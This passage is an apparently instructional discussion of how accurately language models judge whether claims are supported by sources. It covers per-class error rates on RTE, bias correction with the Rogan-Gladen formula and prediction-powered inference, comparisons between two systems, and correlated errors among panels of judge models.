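The four NLI rows are similar, and from them a user would expect a cautious judge that hardly ever accepts an unsupported claim. Balamurali and Cheng found roughly that when the judge compared short answers. But GPT-4o was far too lenient on clinical notes, and on legal briefs it rejected half of the good citations. Differences between the studies' prompts probably explain part of this, but a user's own prompt will differ too.

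NLI scores put general-purpose models in roughly the right order when the differences are large, so they can be used to rule out a model like Llama 3 8B before anyone labels a clinical note. They are also a fair guide when the grading task resembles NLI, with two short texts and one claim. Step 4 holds to that extent, but these studies of prompted models used NLI sets other than RTE and CB. Those two have only 333 validation pairs between them, so they would separate close candidates even less well.

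An NLI score doesn't predict a judge's error rate on a new task, or whether the judge will be too strict or too lenient there, which heavily affects the grades. The score is also misleading for models trained mainly on NLI. It is weak evidence of how a judge will handle the hardest cases, where the claim is on the right topic and mostly in the source's own words but one detail has changed, because NLI sets contain few such pairs. A user can make them in an afternoon by taking 100 supported claims from the material to be graded and altering one number, name or hedge in each. The share of altered claims the judge rejects and the share of originals it accepts are together a better basis for choosing it than any of the NLI scores above.

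## What the remaining errors do to grades

ChatGPT was 85.9% accurate on RTE, so about one verdict in seven was wrong. That figure doesn't measure how many of the errors were wrongly accepted claims and how many were wrongly rejected ones. Two judges with the same accuracy can produce very different grades if one mostly makes the first kind of error and the other mostly makes the second. Step 5 of the argument, that the remaining errors leave the grades usable, therefore depends on the accuracy for each label.

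### Two judges that lean in opposite directions

Qin and colleagues report these per-class accuracies for RTE:

| | Entailed pairs judged correctly (%) | Non-entailed pairs judged correctly (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 92.5 | 78.6 | 85.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 90.8 | 80.1 |

The totals fit the known split of 146 entailed and 131 non-entailed pairs. ChatGPT got 135 and 103 of them right, which makes 238 of 277, or 85.9%. GPT-3.5 got 103 and 119 right, which makes 222, or 80.1%. (Strictly, 103 of 146 is 70.5%, a tenth of a point below the published figure.)

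ChatGPT accepted a hypothesis that the premise didn't support in 28 of its 39 errors, while GPT-3.5 rejected a supported hypothesis in 43 of its 55. Qin and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have led ChatGPT to favor factual statements. They found a similar contrast on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. ChatGPT was right on 88.9% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 84.6% of those whose answer was "no", while GPT-3.5 was right on 81.1% and 90.6%. The contrast is probably not specific to RTE, though a different prompt might change it.

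### A thousand claims

Suppose a user has 1,000 claims to check against their sources, of which 900 are supported, and each judge is exactly as accurate on them as on RTE. These are the expected results, rounded to whole claims:

| | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted, out of 900 | 833 | 635 |
| Unsupported claims accepted, out of 100 | 21 | 9 |
| Share of claims reported as supported | 85.4% | 64.5% |
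| Claims flagged as unsupported | 146 | 355 |
| Flagged claims that really are unsupported | 79 (54%) | 91 (26%) |

The true share is 90%, so both judges make the writer look worse than it is, GPT-3.5 by 25 points. On RTE, ChatGPT erred in the other direction, calling 163 of the 277 pairs entailed, or 58.8%, when the true share was 52.7%. The judge is the same in both cases, but when most claims are supported, it has many chances to reject a good claim and few to accept a bad one, so even a lenient judge reports too low a share.

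Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show where the bias changes direction. The two kinds of error cancel when the true share is

> (1 − non-entailed accuracy) / (2 − entailed accuracy − non-entailed accuracy)

The errors cancel when the true share is 74% for ChatGPT and 24% for GPT-3.5. The judge's reported share is too high when the true share is below that point and too low when it is above. Because errors in opposite directions cancel, an average can be much more accurate than the individual verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge made 24 errors on a labelled sample, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, but its reported rate was only 4 points too low.

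Errors that cancel out in an overall grade still matter to someone who has to act on each verdict. ChatGPT has the higher overall accuracy, but it misses 21 of the 100 unsupported claims, while GPT-3.5 misses 9. An editor who rereads every flagged claim would read 146 claims with ChatGPT and 355 with GPT-3.5. The extra 209 readings would find 12 more unsupported claims, or about one for every 17 readings.

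Whether catching one more error is worth 17 readings depends on how much harm the error would do. A hospital might accept that for discharge summaries, while a company checking product descriptions might not. Both would choose ChatGPT if they went by overall accuracy on RTE.

### Correcting the reported share

A user who only needs the average can undo the bias if the judge's per-class accuracies are known. The reported share consists of the supported claims that the judge accepts and the unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts:

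> reported share = true share × entailed accuracy + (1 − true share) × (1 − non-entailed accuracy)

Solving for the true share gives

> true share = (reported share + non-entailed accuracy − 1) / (entailed accuracy + non-entailed accuracy − 1)

For ChatGPT, this is (0.854 + 0.786 − 1) / (0.925 + 0.786 − 1) = 0.640 / 0.711, or 90%. For GPT-3.5, it is (0.645 + 0.908 − 1) / (0.706 + 0.908 − 1) = 0.553 / 0.614, which is also 90%. The two judges' estimates differed by 21 points before correction. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language models used as judges.

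The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often. Because the formula divides by J, any error in the other numbers has a larger effect on the result as the judge gets worse.

RTE is too small to measure even a good judge's accuracy precisely. The Wilson interval for ChatGPT's accuracy on entailed pairs (135 of 146) runs from 87% to 96%. Putting those two values in the formula gives corrected shares of 98% and 86%. The interval for non-entailed pairs is wider, at 71% to 85%, but it moves the corrected share only between 89% and 91%, because only a tenth of the claims here are unsupported.

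### Error rates from other material

A more serious problem is that the user's claims may be harder or easier than RTE's pairs. Suppose ChatGPT still accepts 92.5% of the supported claims but rejects only 60% of the unsupported ones, because they are subtler than RTE's negative pairs. It then accepts 40 unsupported claims instead of 21, and 87.25% of all claims. If the user puts RTE's 78.6% into the formula, the estimated share of supported claims is (0.8725 + 0.786 − 1) / 0.711, or 92.6%.

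The raw figure was 2.75 points too low and the corrected one is 2.6 points too high, so the correction has achieved almost nothing. It has also given the user false confidence, since a corrected figure looks more trustworthy than a raw one. The size of this error is

> share of unsupported claims × (non-entailed accuracy used − actual non-entailed accuracy) / J

If only half the claims were supported, the same mistake would make the estimate 13 points too high. A change in accuracy on supported claims distorts the estimate more when most claims are supported. If ChatGPT accepted 85% of the supported claims instead of 92.5%, with everything else as on RTE, the corrected share would be 80.5% instead of 90%.

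Real changes can be larger than these. In the clinical study by Munnangi and colleagues, experts judged about 70% of the pairs to be supported, and GPT-4o about 78%. Correcting that 78% with GPT-4o's accuracies on the four ordinary NLI sets would give 89%, 92%, 95% or an impossible 103%, depending on the set. All four are further from the experts' 70% than the uncorrected 78% is.

Lee and colleagues present the formula as robust to a change of material in which the share of supported claims rises or falls but the judge's accuracy within each class stays the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proves that when this accuracy does change, the figure taken from the old material is wrong to the extent that the new material contains more of the items on which the judge does unusually well or badly.

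For example, suppose a judge rejects 90% of claims that contradict the source and 50% of claims that only add a detail. If 72% of the unsupported claims in the old material are contradictions, the judge rejects about 79% of the unsupported claims there. If only 25% are contradictions in the new material, it rejects 60%. The old rate overstates the new one by about 19 points, even though the judge is just as accurate on each kind of claim.

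### Labelling some of the claims

The remedy is to have people label some of the claims the judge is grading. The simplest way to use those labels is to measure the judge's accuracy on each class and put the results into the formula, but this needs enough labels of each class. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labelled negatives for its film data, and three of the four corrected film shares came out below zero. A random sample of 30 from the 1,000 claims would also contain about three unsupported ones.

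*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labelled items per group were too few to give a precise corrected figure. It adds that labelling more of the same items would narrow the interval but wouldn't show that the accuracies hold on the material of interest.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates only the judge's average error, rather than its two accuracies separately. Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 claims, chosen at random, and find 180 supported, while the judge accepts 171 of the same 200. The judge's figure for this sample is therefore 4.5 points too low. It accepts 85.4% of the other 800 claims, so the estimate of the share supported is 85.4% plus 4.5 points, or 89.9%.

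This calculation works whatever errors the judge makes, because the sample measures their net effect. But the sample must come from the same material as the claims being graded. If the 200 labelled claims came from a different writer and only half of them were supported, ChatGPT would mark 57% as supported, which is 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 points from 85.4% would then give an incorrect estimate of 78%. The older formula would give the correct estimate in this case, provided the per-class accuracies were the same for both writers.

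A later version, PPI++, also adjusts how much the judge counts. It starts from the human labels and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's verdicts on the two sets of claims:

> estimate = human share on labelled claims + λ × (judge's share on unlabelled claims − judge's share on labelled claims)

The estimate doesn't use the judge's verdicts when λ is 0 and is ordinary PPI when λ is 1. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts track the human labels, and is about 0.41 for ChatGPT in this example.

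Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of each method. If the 1,000 claims are a random sample of the writer's work, their formulas give these 95% margins of error for the example, with 200 claims labelled and 800 not:

| Method | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±4.2 |
| Rogan and Gladen's formula | ±6.5 |
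| PPI | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 |

Two of the three methods that use the judge do worse than ignoring it. The judge's errors add noise, and dividing by J magnifies that noise. Lee and colleagues found the same for their own method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot responses is better. None of the seven judges they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, gave a more precise corrected estimate than the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1 mini did give a more precise estimate on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

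#### How much labelling a judge can save

PPI++ does help, and Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much. If people label m of N claims, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, the result is about as precise as

> m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

human labels without a judge. ChatGPT's ρ² in the example is 0.36, so 200 labels become worth 282. The judge's 800 other verdicts have done the work of 82 human labels. GPT-3.5's ρ² is 0.15, and its 800 verdicts are worth only 27.

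Running the judge on more claims soon stops helping. A million extra verdicts from ChatGPT would make the 200 human labels as informative as 315 at most, and would shrink the margin of error only from 3.5 points to 3.3. The remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the judge's errors precisely, and only more human labels can reduce it.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if its ρ² is at least about 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. Neither threshold corresponds to a fixed accuracy on RTE, because ρ² also depends on the share of claims that are supported. If half the claims were supported instead of 90%, ChatGPT's ρ² would rise to 0.52 with the same per-class accuracies. A judge helps least when unsupported claims are rare, because its false alarms then outnumber the few real errors.

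Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a general version of this limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method that removes the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. Here, the limit applies to any judge whose verdicts are right no more often than the writer's claims are supported. If 98% of a writer's claims are supported, the judge would need to be more than 98% accurate to exceed this limit. In practice, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings close to half.

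Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system. That is the minimum for the statistics to be valid, and in the example it would leave a margin of about 9 points. The labelled claims also have to be a random sample that was not used to improve the judge's prompt. A prompt tuned on those claims will do better on them than on the rest, so the correction will be too small.

Using earlier results to choose which claims to label next also breaks the usual assumptions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on the method assumes a fixed sampling plan, though recent extensions allow adaptive ones.

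A correction is still needed when the judge agrees with every label in a small sample, because without it PPI would make no allowance for the judge's errors. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to the labelled sample, one wrongly accepted and one wrongly rejected, and disclosing this in the report.

### Comparing two writers

People often use a judge to find out which of two systems is better, and they may not need the true shares for that. If ChatGPT is equally accurate on both systems' claims, its errors multiply every difference by J, so a real difference of 10 points shows up as 7.1. The ranking is still correct on average.

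A judge can rank two systems wrongly if it is more accurate on one system's output than on the other's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large judged the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to exam-style biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so no shared correction could have suited both.

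PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler advises reporting J for each system and claiming less when J is low or differs between systems. The task was marking exam answers, not judging entailment, and the values of J were extreme. But the problem could easily arise with summaries if one summariser copies sentences and the other rewrites them.

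*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that when two versions of one system are compared, correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one can make the comparison less accurate, even though the judge should make similar mistakes on both. When the versions are nearly equal, most of the error in the comparison comes from small changes in how the judge treats them, and the correction divides that part of the error by J. With ChatGPT's J on RTE, that part would grow by 41%.

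A high rate of agreement with people doesn't rule any of this out. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still be biased by 10 points in either direction. If it favours one system and disfavours the other, it can reverse a true difference of almost 20 points. Significance tests on raw verdicts can't distinguish this kind of consistent bias from a real difference. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge agreed closely with people (a kappa of 0.81), but about 37% of tests on its raw verdicts found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%.

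### Whether more judges help

Another way to reduce errors is to ask several models and take the majority verdict. If nine models each chose between two labels, were right two-thirds of the time, and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 86% of the time. But models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly language models' errors correlate. Nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, labelled 1,000 MNLI items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human labels per item. Kohli counted a model's label as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The models' error rates ranged from 28.2% to 35.6%, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

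When k votes all have the same correlation φ with one another, their average is as noisy as that of k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. For the nine models, this is

> 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The loss also shows in the accuracy of the majority verdict. The last column gives Kohli's estimate for judges that have the same individual error rates but err independently of one another:

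| Items | Best single model (%) | Majority of nine (%) | Majority if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI (which of two explanations fits better) | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |

Comparing panels with the best model slightly understates their benefit, because nobody can tell which model is best without labelled items. On MNLI, the average model was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel would be 4 or 5 points more accurate, on average, than a model picked at random.

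The MNLI items also make the models look worse than they would on most grading tasks, because ChaosNLI overrepresents disputed cases. At least 80 of the 100 people agreed on a label for only 179 of Kohli's 1,000 items. On the others, a shared "error" may be a reasonable reading, and some errors only confuse neutral with contradiction.

Disputed items don't account for the whole correlation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 clear items. Using different prompts didn't reduce the correlation, and asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

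Choosing models from different companies made little difference either. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder version of the same problem for ten open-weight judges on other tasks. Their average correlation was about 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Neither model family nor prompt style explained the shared errors.

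When the models on a panel share a bias, the panel's average grade has it too. For example, if all nine models tend to accept claims that add one small detail, so will the majority. Two hundred human labels would reveal this bias, but adding eight more judges would not, because they would share it.

A panel may be more useful for deciding which claims a person should read. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, compared with 63.1% of the majority verdicts on the rest. An editor could start with the claims the models disagree on. The unanimous verdicts still need spot checks, because 9.1% were wrong. If the models erred independently, they would almost never all be wrong on the same item.
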